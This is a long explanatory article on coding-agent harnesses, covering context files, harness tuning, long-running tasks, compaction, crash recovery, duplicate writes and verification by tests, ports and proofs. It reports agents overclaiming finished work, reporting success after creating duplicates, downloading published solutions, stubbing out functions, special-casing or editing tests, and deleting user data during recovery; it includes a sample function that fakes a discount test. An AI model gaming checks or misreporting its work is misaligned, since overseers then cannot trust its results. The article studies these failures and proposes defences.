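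The files did change the agents' behavior. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But descriptions of the repository's layout didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner, probably because agents can list the folders themselves.

That result counts less against OpenAI's map because the map mainly points to plans and design decisions, which an agent couldn't easily reconstruct from the code. The study also wouldn't detect the benefit of a file that made the agent follow the team's conventions, because it counted a task as successful if its tests passed. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to necessary instructions that the repository doesn't already contain, such as unusual conventions.

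The models in this study date from 2025, and each agent attempted each task only once per setting. A later study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), tested two agents and compared ways of supplying the same kind of material, such as providing the whole file at the start or giving hints about where to look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which grades the evidence for common practices, lists both studies under "Null or conflicting result".

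### Gains from tuning a harness

Some reported effects of the harness are much larger. Trivedy reported that LangChain's coding agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal, while the model stayed the same. Luck probably doesn't explain a gain of about twelve tasks. But the team found its improvements by studying failed runs, so some may suit this benchmark better than other work.

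Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the tuning in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. They began with a harness that had only a shell tool and ran it on the same benchmark with GPT-5.4. After each round, one agent analysed the failures and another edited the harness, predicting which tasks each edit would fix or break. The next round tested those predictions, and the system reversed edits that hadn't worked. The best harness from ten rounds scored 77.0%, up from 69.7%.

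The researchers then added each type of change to the original harness separately. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Harness | Main addition | Score | Tasks solved out of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 69.7% | 62 |
| Memory only | 12 lessons from earlier failures | 75.3% | 67 |
| Tools only | A shell that displays hints from nearby files | 73.0% | 65 |
| Middleware only | A compulsory check before finishing | 71.9% | 64 |
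| System prompt only | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | 60 |
| All four | All of the above | 77.0% | 68.5 (average) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from memory, tools and middleware (code that runs between the steps of the loop), while advice in the system prompt doesn't help. This fits the case for enforced rules, but the evidence is weak. The middleware and the system prompt each changed the result by only two tasks, and running the same agent twice could easily produce a difference that large. Memory, the most successful addition, consists of written lessons, so it is also a form of advice. It may differ from the system prompt in that its advice is specific. The lessons also came from failures on the same benchmark that the team used to score it.

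The gains from individual parts can't simply be summed. The three helpful additions gained a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but all four changes together gained only 7.3. On the hardest 30 tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%. Several components made the agent recheck its work, and the repeated checks used up its time.

When the team moved the finished harness to SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, it solved 75.6% of tasks, compared with 75.2% for the original. The difference is two tasks, but the finished harness used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench, it also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, with the largest gain on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

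The editing agent was much better at predicting improvements than damage. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix did improve, but it foresaw only 11% of the tasks its edits broke. Developers who tune a harness by hand may also fail to foresee what their changes will break, which is a good reason to rerun all the old tasks after each change.

### Swapping one harness for another

mini-SWE-agent is a small harness, but its makers reported a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified in spring 2026, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex, both large commercial products. These figures came from different models and settings, so they show that a small harness can do well, but not how much the harness affects success.

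Liu and Han (2026) made a fairer comparison in October in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated identical runs to measure how much the results varied by chance. They also cut off web access, because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published solution from GitHub in 71% of their runs in early trials.

On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the result of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. No harness was consistently best.

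The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36, 37 and 36 of these tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code scored 95.1%, about two points ahead of the others, but this lead wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, then the shell, and then tried a version from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal results on the hardest set.

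These results concern the part of the harness that its maker supplies, not the linters, documents and clean-up agents that a team adds to its own repository, so they neither support nor refute OpenAI's approach. Benchmark tasks also come with a clear description and last at most a few hours, whereas OpenAI's rules were meant to keep a growing product coherent over months.

Some combinations of model and harness did produce real differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks. The likely cause was replies that hit the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after such a reply, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

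*Harness or Model?* (2026) found a similar split on a private set of 80 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse than a neutral one on repository tasks but nearly 24 points better on programming-contest problems. There were only 19 contest problems, so the size of the second difference is very uncertain.

The harness matters more when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model's context window to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of a harness on 169 tasks. One kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Many current models have far larger windows, but a developer who runs a small model on a local machine could see a similar benefit.

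The choice of harness often affects cost more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that harnesses changed success rates by at most 8 points but token use by a factor of 40. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every model call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success.

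A short prompt doesn't guarantee a low bill, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent, the smallest of the three harnesses, took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 for Claude Code. It used the most tokens because it sent its entire history again at each step. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses' costs differed by less than 10%.

Anyone choosing a harness should therefore test it with the model they plan to use, and run each combination at least twice. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would miss a 13-point difference about half the time. Even with 445 tasks, a single run of each harness can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

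## Keeping a long task on course and recovering from crashes

Some agents work on projects that last for days and fill many context windows, but the number of steps is a poor guide to the risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. The only two that changed anything in the outside world were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. The paper calls a task long-horizon when its result depends on keeping track of earlier work or recovering from earlier problems, however many steps that takes.

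Suppose the shop's owner now wants a completely new website, with customer accounts, product search, discount codes and gift cards.

### How long tasks fail

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes two ways Claude Opus 4.5 failed when given a one-line request to build a copy of the claude.ai website. First, the agent tended to attempt the whole application at once, and often ran out of context with a feature half written and undocumented. The next session had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the application to work again. Second, later in a project, a new session would see that much of the application already worked and declare the job done.

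Agents still often stop early. *SkillHorizon* (2026) gave five models increasingly large workloads. The average share of goals they completed fell from 90.4% on the smallest workload to 46.8% on the largest, and agents increasingly stopped with plenty of work and tool calls left. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), running out of time was the main failure, but 14 runs earned at least 75% of the available score and then ended with substantial time remaining.

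Agents often fail to disclose unfinished work in their final reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent hadn't finished the review it was asked for. In 52.8% of them the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Training may contribute to this by rewarding work that looks finished, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

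As the context window fills, models recall information less accurately, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot". Some also start wrapping up their work when they believe they are near the limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 could track how many tokens it had left, and Anthropic's prompting guide advised developers to tell the model that the harness would compact the context automatically, so that it wouldn't stop early to save space.

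### One feature per session

Anthropic's November design uses a special prompt for the first session only. In that session, an initialising agent prepares the project:

1. It expands the request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it. The claude.ai copy had more than 200, all marked as failing.
2. It writes `init.sh`, a set-up script that later sessions use to start the application.
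3. It creates `claude-progress.txt`, where each session will record what it did.
4. It commits these files to the repository.

Every later session starts with an empty context and a prompt for a coding agent. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, set out what that agent does:

1. It checks which folder it is in and reads the progress file.
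2. It runs the set-up script and a quick test, to make sure that the application still works.
3. It picks exactly one failing feature.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it commits the code and marks the feature as passing.
6. If any features are still failing, the harness starts another session.

In the shop's list, the entry for discount codes might look like this:

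```
{
  "description": "A customer can use a discount code",
  "steps": [
    "Put a $20 item in the basket",
    "Enter the code SAVE10",
    "Check that the total is $18",
    "Reload the page and check the total again"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

After finishing it, the agent could leave this note in the progress file:

```
Session 7
- Discount codes work and are committed.
- One code per order. The owner decided this.
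- Price calculations are now in pricing.py.
- Next: gift cards.
```

Working on one feature at a time makes a session less likely to run out of context halfway through something. A new agent that sees 140 failing features also has less reason to treat the project as finished. Anthropic asks each session to leave code clean enough to merge, so the next session doesn't begin with repairs.

The coding agent marks its own work as passing, which is the weak point of this design. Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that removing or editing tests was unacceptable, and chose the JSON format shown above because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text with headings. Neither measure prevents a bad edit. A stricter harness could let the agent change only the `passes` field, or run the steps itself. *Push Your Agent* (2026) describes a controller that intercepts the agent's final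 message and keeps the run going until an external check has confirmed the required number of items.

A long list written on the first day can also lock in mistakes. Wilson said the initialising agent could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out bad design decisions. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had demonstrated the method only on web applications and hadn't established whether one general coding agent works better than several specialised ones.

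Developers can get much of the benefit from a short script. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes one such script, the "Ralph loop", which Geoffrey Huntley and Ryan Carson popularised. It picks an unfinished task, calls an agent with a fresh context, runs the tests, updates the task list and progress file, and starts again.

### Compaction and context resets

A context reset means starting each session afresh. In a March 2026 article, Anthropic compares resets with compaction, which most coding harnesses use by default.

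| | Compaction | Context reset |
|---|---|---|
| What continues | The same session, with a shortened history | A new agent with an empty context |
| What the agent receives | Usually a summary written by the model | A written handover and the project's files |
| Advantage | Keeps the work continuous | Gives a clean start, which also removes context anxiety |
| Drawback | Context anxiety can persist | Adds complexity, tokens and delay, and depends on a good handover |

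With either method, the choice of what to keep comes before anyone knows what the later work will need. Repeated summarizing makes this worse. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each new summary in Codex, Claude Code and several other agents builds on the previous one, so it can only discard more of the original conversation.

Two experiments from late 2026 measured what summaries leave out. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing command-line programs under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summarising prompt asked the model to keep the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

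However, more frequent compaction hardly changed the scores of the two models with million-token windows that compacted regularly. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but not the rules, which existed only in the conversation. They found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions with people. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. The study doesn't show that losing a rule leads agents to break it, because the observed cheating began before the first compaction.

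Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a case in which an agent lost track of a decision after compaction. The agent, running on the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, had worked out how to fix a text-copying problem by hooking into its harness's own copy function. Its context was compacted before it had written the code, and it then told the user that this approach was impossible. When the researchers reran the session from just before compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with the harness's default summary.

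The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarising model didn't receive. Woolford and Suzuki's method, which keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, preserved the plan in 24 of 35 runs. When GPT-6.1 Terra took over the same session, it kept the plan in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of the researchers' method. The researchers chose this session because compaction had already gone wrong in it, so these figures don't measure how often compaction derails an agent in general.

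Both experiments suggest writing decisions and prohibitions to a file as soon as someone makes them, so that the harness can add the file to the prompt after every compaction. Codex already restores its initial context at that point, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), but this may not include a rule typed halfway through the session. A linter or permission setting can enforce some rules even if the summary omits them.

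### Harness parts that go out of date

Context resets were essential for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its context anxiety was too strong for compaction alone. When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour had disappeared. The resets still took time and used tokens, so Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson place the change one model later, at Opus 4.6. Whichever is right, developers should test for the behaviour instead of relying on a model's name.

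Anthropic concludes that every part of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, and that this assumption may be wrong or stop being true. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages, and the agent still built coherently for more than two hours. It kept a planning agent, because the coding agent built a less complete application without one. It also kept a separate evaluator, though only difficult tasks still justified the cost.

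To find the parts that no longer help, Anthropic first removed many at once. Performance fell, but it couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so it then removed one at a time. In July 2026, it made a larger cut, deleting over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. But Salle and colleagues' results show that a benchmark score can stay the same while an agent loses instructions that a user cares about. A team that switches to a smaller, cheaper model may also have to restore parts that a stronger one didn't need.

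The lesson doesn't extend to everything in a harness. Spending limits remain useful with a better model, and machines will still crash.

### Separating the log, the harness and the sandbox

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service, Managed Agents, that originally ran each agent's harness, files and session history in one container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The session was lost if the container failed. When a container stopped responding, engineers couldn't easily tell whether the problem was in the harness, the network or the container itself, and to investigate they had to open a shell inside the container, which often held users' data.

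Anthropic then split the system into three parts that can fail separately. The session is a log of everything that has happened, and new events can only go at the end. The harness runs the agent loop and writes events to the log, while the sandbox carries out commands and file edits. (This split also let Anthropic keep credentials out of the sandbox.)

Suppose the sandbox dies while the shop's agent is running tests:

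1. The harness treats the failure as an error from the tool call and passes it to the model.
2. If the model decides to try again, the harness can create a new container from a standard recipe.
3. The agent continues with its conversation intact.

Edits that existed only in the old container are probably gone, so it helps if the agent regularly pushes its commits to a remote repository.

If the harness dies instead, the recovery is different:

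1. A new harness starts and receives the session's identifier.
2. It fetches the log from outside the failed process.
3. It resumes from the last recorded event.

The redesign also made replies start sooner. Previously, every session waited for its container before the model could start, even if it never used the container. Now the harness creates a container only when the agent needs one. The time to the first token fell by about 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile, the level that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed. These figures don't show how often sessions recover from crashes.

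The log also keeps the full history after a compaction, and the harness can retrieve any part of it. But an agent may not use stored history well. In Salle and colleagues' tests, saving the whole conversation to a file before each compaction brought no improvement.

### A database change that runs twice

Resuming from the last recorded event is safe only if the log matches what happened. Suppose the shop celebrates its new website by giving every customer $5 of credit, and the agent makes the change in the database:

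1. The harness logs the agent's request to add 500 cents to every customer's balance.
2. The database makes the change.
3. The harness crashes before it can log the result.
4. A new harness reads the log and finds a request with no result.
5. It sends the request again, and every customer now has $10.

The new harness can't determine from the log alone whether the database carried out the request or never received it. Changing when the harness writes to the log doesn't solve this, because the harness can always crash after the database acts but before logging that it did.

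An operation identifier does solve it. The harness chooses the identifier before the first attempt, saves it in the log and uses it again for every retry. The database stores the identifier in the same transaction as the change, which means that it keeps both or neither:

```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO completed_operations (id)
  VALUES ('launch-credit');
UPDATE customers
  SET credit_cents = credit_cents + 500;
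COMMIT;
```

The `id` column accepts each value only once. On a retry, the `INSERT` fails, the script stops and cancels the transaction, and the balances stay as they were. Some outside services offer the same protection through an "idempotency key" sent with the request. If the shop's payment company receives the same key twice, it returns the result of the original charge instead of charging the card again.

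The other method is to check the current state before retrying, which works well when the change leaves an unmistakable trace. If the agent was adding a `discount_code` column to the orders table, the new harness can look for the column. If the agent was adding launch credit to a customer's account, the balance is less useful, because the customer may have had credit already or spent some since. The harness would need to look for a "launch credit" entry in the account history.

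A check can also come too early. If the database is still working on the first request when the new harness looks for that entry, the harness finds nothing and sends the request again, and both go through. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking can rule this out unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Until it takes effect, a delayed request looks exactly like one that never arrived.

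Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services with deliberate faults. If a write had finished but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying and created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. If the request was still in progress, they created duplicates in 56%. When every write accepted an idempotency key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported success.

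Changed keys are a bigger problem when an agent rewrites its code after an error. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in which a block of code had failed after making some of its changes. They estimate that the agent's recovery did harm in about 25% of such cases (95% interval: 16% to 34%). Most of these runs used older or smaller models. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated a completed action, while the others deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

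In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov asked a model to supply its own identifiers. This didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier after rewriting the code. Recognising repeats by their content would also have matched legitimate actions, such as putting a product back in the basket after a failed order. For a planned change like the launch credit, the shop can avoid both problems by keeping the script in the repository under a fixed name and using that name as the identifier.

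### Restoring the agent and undoing its actions

The session log can restore the agent's conversation, and the repository can restore its files, but neither can take back the extra $5. Rewinding the agent to the moment before the launch credit may even cause another duplicate, because the job will appear unfinished. AgentRewind, a research system that Li describes, restores an agent's context and files but treats calls to outside services as irreversible and replays them from its log. Rolling back a release has a similar limit, since every account would still hold $10.

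Reversing the effect takes a new action, which may not fully restore the original state. If the shop subtracts $5 from every balance, customers who have already spent all $10 will owe the shop money. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged. Agents rarely repair such damage. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, it remained at the end of the run in 49 of 51 harmful recoveries.

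A harness that resumes a session therefore needs to keep a list, separate from the conversation, of the changes the agent has made or attempted in the outside world, and mark any unconfirmed ones for checking. The list can be short, and for the run of 98 actions it would have had two entries.

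## Checking work by running it

A harness can keep an agent running for days and restart it after a crash, but this does not show whether the agent's code works. The most direct way to find out is to run an executable check, such as a test, type checker, linter or proof checker, which returns a pass or a fail regardless of the agent's opinion of its own work.

### Change, run, read, repair

Suppose the shop's agent has just written its first version of discount codes.

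1. The agent runs the checkout tests.
2. One test fails, and the harness adds the output to the prompt:

```
FAILED test_discount_covers_whole_basket
  basket: 2 items at 2000 cents, code SAVE10
  expected total: 3600
  actual total:   3800
```

3. The model works out from the two totals that its code discounted only one of the items.
4. It edits the calculation and reruns the test, which passes.
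5. It runs all the other tests, because the repair may have broken something else.

The loop ends when everything passes or the agent reaches its limit on steps or cost. A bare "FAILED" in step 2 would not have shown the model what went wrong, so it's worth writing tests that print the expected and actual results.

The same loop works on a running application. In OpenAI's million-line project, as Lopopolo describes it, Codex restarts the application after each fix, repeats the workload and goes through a user's steps in the interface. If something is still wrong, it starts again.

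### Cheap checks first

There's little point in spending ten minutes in a browser on code that doesn't compile, so developers usually run the quickest checks first.

| Check | Usual cost | What it covers | What it could miss in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatter | Under a second | The layout of the code | Everything the code does |
| Type checker or compiler | Seconds to minutes | Whether the parts fit together | A discount that the code adds instead of subtracting |
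| Unit tests | Seconds to minutes | Single functions, on chosen inputs | A correct calculation that the checkout page never calls |
| End-to-end tests in a browser | Minutes | A customer's whole path through the site | Two customers using a single-use code at the same moment |
| Performance limits | Minutes | Speed or memory use under a set load | A wrong price that appears quickly |
| Proof | Hours to years to write | A stated property, for every input within stated limits | Anything the property leaves out |

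Fast checks are still needed alongside slower, broader ones. A browser test that buys one $20 item covers more of the system than a unit test, but fifty unit tests can check fifty prices in a fraction of the time.

Checks also reject good code. Some tests are "flaky", meaning their results change even when the code hasn't. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a self-test whose result depended on the sandbox it ran in. An agent that trusts such a failure may try to fix working code, so it should first run the failing test on the old version of the code.

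### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 70% of the agent's attempts are right, and the tests accept 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the tests accept 66.5 of the 70 right ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. That makes 72.5 accepted attempts, of which 66.5, or 92%, are right.

In general, if r is the share of attempts that are right, a the share of right attempts that the check accepts, and b the share of wrong attempts that it accepts:

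```
share of accepted work that is right = r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b)
```

The false-acceptance rate, b, makes a large difference. The table keeps r at 70% and a at 95%.

| Wrong attempts that the check accepts | Accepted work that is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 95% | 70% |

In the last row the check accepts right and wrong work equally often, so it may as well not exist.

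An r of 70% is realistic for some projects. Microsoft tried GitHub's coding agent for ten months on the .NET runtime, a very large open-source codebase. According to daily.dev's summary, 67.9% of the agent's pull requests succeeded, ranging from 54.5% for performance work to 84.7% for clean-up. Success meant that the team merged the change, which doesn't guarantee that the change was right. If these rates were the true values of r, 85% of the performance changes accepted by the check in the example would be right, compared with 96% of the clean-up changes, so passing the same tests is weaker evidence that a change is right when the task is harder.

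If the agent discards each rejected attempt and starts afresh with the same 70% chance of being right, retrying until an attempt passes doesn't raise the 92% chance that accepted code is right. It only increases the number of tasks that end with accepted code. With one attempt per task, 6 tasks in 100 end with wrong code accepted and 27.5 end with no code accepted. With unlimited retries, all 100 end with accepted code, and about 8 of them are wrong.

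Retrying does more harm when tasks vary in difficulty, as real tasks do. Suppose the agent always solves 70 of the 100 tasks and never solves the other 30. After the first round of attempts, 92% of the accepted work is right, as before. But if each new wrong attempt has a 20% chance of passing the tests and the agent keeps retrying, wrong solutions to all 30 will eventually pass, and only 70% of the accepted work will be right. A harness should therefore cap the number of attempts and treat a pass on the ninth try with more suspicion than a pass on the first.

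A second check helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Two independent checks, each as good as the one above, would together accept only 4% of wrong attempts, and 98% of the work that passed both would be right.

Most teams don't know their false-acceptance rate, but they can estimate it by planting bugs and counting how many the tests miss. If the tests miss 10 of 50 planted bugs, the rate is about 20% for bugs of that kind, though an agent's real mistakes may be subtler.

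### When the old program supplies the test

Someone normally has to decide what a program should do before anyone can test it. A port, which moves a program to another language without changing what it does, avoids most of that work because the old version already shows what the new one should do.

The strictest way to check new code against the old version is to compare their outputs directly. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the developer who had ported LibJS, the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine, to Rust with the help of Claude Code and Codex. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port took about two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines.

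GitHub did a far larger port, moving its Copilot runtime, the harness behind the company's coding agents, to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) puts the new version at 800,000 lines of production code. Agents wrote most of it in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in tokens. Teammates reviewed the work, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

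The team therefore relied heavily on the existing end-to-end tests. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) explains that the team replaced the old TypeScript code piece by piece, through 128 pull requests, and ran those tests against the replacement code throughout. GitHub kept shipping releases in the meantime (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026) and had moved Copilot's command-line program to the new runtime by late August (GitHub, 2026). Working in pieces also makes a failure easier to trace, because the newest piece is the first place to look. Downie doesn't report how many faults appeared after release, so the other large port of 2026 is more useful on that point.

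### What Bun's tests caught and missed

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a model that Anthropic hadn't yet released.)

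Sumner used a series of checks, each slower and broader than the one before:

1. The compiler found about 16,000 errors in the translated code. A script saved them to files, and the agents worked through them like a to-do list.
2. Simple commands had to run without crashing. At first even `bun --version` failed.
3. The agents then worked through Bun's own tests. These were in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run on the new version as they stood. The first full run in the CI/CD pipeline had failures in 972 test files, and two days later 23 files still failed.
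4. Sumner merged the port only after the full suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On Debian Linux alone, that meant 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual assertions.

Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test, and confirmed by hand that the tests were running. Two model reviewers also examined each change, so the success can't be credited to the tests alone.

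The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code updated a list inside an assertion (a runtime check), and that update ran in every build. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler strips out of release builds, so those builds skipped the update and live reloading broke in some React projects. The debug build still ran the update, so no test of that build could have caught the mistake.

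Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent had put in with a comment about replacing it later. This placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit the lower limit, but a test suite made of small projects wouldn't.

The Rust version also failed one of the old tests because of an improvement. The test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun returned an error. The Rust version used less memory for this job and read the file successfully.

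After the merge, the team added continuous fuzzing, in which a program generates unusual inputs to find ones that cause trouble. It ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. Bun 1.4.0, the first Rust version, also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. The old test suite hadn't stopped any of those from reaching users, and a port that only matched the old behaviour would have kept them.

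Nineteen regressions is few for a change of about a million lines, but the count includes only those found by 8 July, before the general release of version 1.4.0. Claude Code had been running on the port since 17 June. Willison checked this independently by searching the Claude Code program file, which contained the names of 563 Rust source files.

A new feature has no old version to compare against. The agent often writes the tests too, and in Microsoft's trial 65.7% of the lines it added were test code. If the shop's agent works from the mistaken assumption that customers can combine discount codes, it will probably write code that allows this and a test that requires it, and the test will pass. daily.dev's summary also mentions that generated tests may encode incorrect behaviour.

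### How agents pass a check without doing the task

At one stage Sumner told the agents to get all of Bun's packages to compile. Claude began replacing the functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the function's job. It also wrote long comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable. Sumner then told the model reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

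An agent can get round a test in a similar way. Suppose the only test for discount codes buys a $20 item with the code SAVE10 and expects to pay $18. This function passes:

```
def total_after_discount(price, code):
    if price == 2000 and code == "SAVE10":
        return 1800
    return price
```

No other customer gets a discount. The agent could also change the expected total in the test, mark the test as skipped, or look up the answer, as models did in Liu and Han's early trials when they downloaded published solutions. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026), agents preparing code for formal verification tried to modify the developers' own assertions, which the rules prohibited.

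An agent can do this without intending to deceive. If it was told to "make the tests pass", deleting a failing test satisfies that instruction even if discount codes still don't work.

Even a few cheats matter, because a cheat is a wrong attempt designed to pass. Suppose 8 of the 30 wrong attempts in the earlier example are cheats, and the check accepts all 8 along with a fifth of the other 22. The share of accepted work that is right then drops from 92% to 84%.

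### Tests the agent can't edit or predict

The obvious defence is to take away the agent's ability to change the tests. Shanmuganathan and colleagues let their agent read the whole project but write to only one folder. The shop's agent needs to edit more than that, so its pipeline could do the following with each pull request:

1. Take the agent's version of the program.
2. Restore the tests, and the settings that control them, from the main version of the repository.
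3. Run the tests on a machine that the agent can't reach.
4. Compare the number of tests that ran, and the number skipped, with the previous run.

Agents sometimes have good reasons to change a test. The shop could have its agent propose those changes in a separate pull request for a person to approve.

The result needs protection too, or an agent could present an old pass as a new one. Hua describes Proof-or-Stop, a system that accepts a result only if it matches digital fingerprints of the exact code, rules and commands used to produce it. In an offline test, it rejected 18 types of tampering. Hua's own pipeline signs its results outside the agent's sandbox, but the checks share a virtual machine and a user account with the step that publishes the software, which weakens the separation.

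Read-only tests don't stop special-casing, because the agent can still read the expected answers. Hidden tests prevent it, at least at first. The agent uses the visible tests to find and fix its mistakes, and the pipeline runs the hidden tests after the agent finishes. If the harness then shows the agent each hidden failure in full and lets it try again, the hidden tests gradually become visible. Returning only pass or fail slows this, and limiting the number of attempts slows it further.

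A property-based test takes a different approach. The developer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and the testing tool makes up the inputs:

```
@given(price=integers(min_value=0, max_value=1_000_000))
def test_save10(price):
    total = total_after_discount(price, "SAVE10")
    assert abs(10 * total - 9 * price) < 10
```

The last line requires the total to be within one cent of 90% of the price. The fake function above would fail almost immediately, as it is right only when the item costs $20 or almost nothing. Reading this test does little to help the agent fake a solution, because the easiest way to pass it for a million prices is to calculate the discount correctly.

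But the rule has to be strong enough. If it required only that the total stay between zero and the full price, the fake function would pass every time. Random inputs can also miss a rare case, such as a bug that affects one price in a million.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can rule out such rare cases. Someone states a property precisely, a person or a model writes a proof that the code has it, and a small, trusted program checks every step. Who wrote the proof doesn't matter, because the checker rejects any faulty step.

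Writing proofs by hand is too slow for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Researchers are now giving some of this work to agents.

A proof covers only the property that someone stated. Suppose the shop proves that its checkout can't crash with a memory error on any basket of up to 100 items. The proof wouldn't cover larger baskets, and it wouldn't show that the total is right, so the checkout could still charge every customer double.

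A proof also depends on how the surrounding code is described. Shanmuganathan and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-6 Luna prepare single functions for CBMC, a tool that searches for inputs that break an assertion. The agent had to write stand-ins for the rest of the program. CBMC may miss a real bug if a stand-in leaves out a value that the real code can return, so the researchers used a separate formal check to compare the stand-ins with the originals. Another check stopped 11 false alarms.

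In a test of this method on three past bugs, two in the data-transfer tool curl and one in the library libuv, CBMC found all three. On the corrected versions, it proved only the libuv function safe. The result for the two curl functions was "unknown", which is easy to mistake for a pass because CBMC reported no violation.

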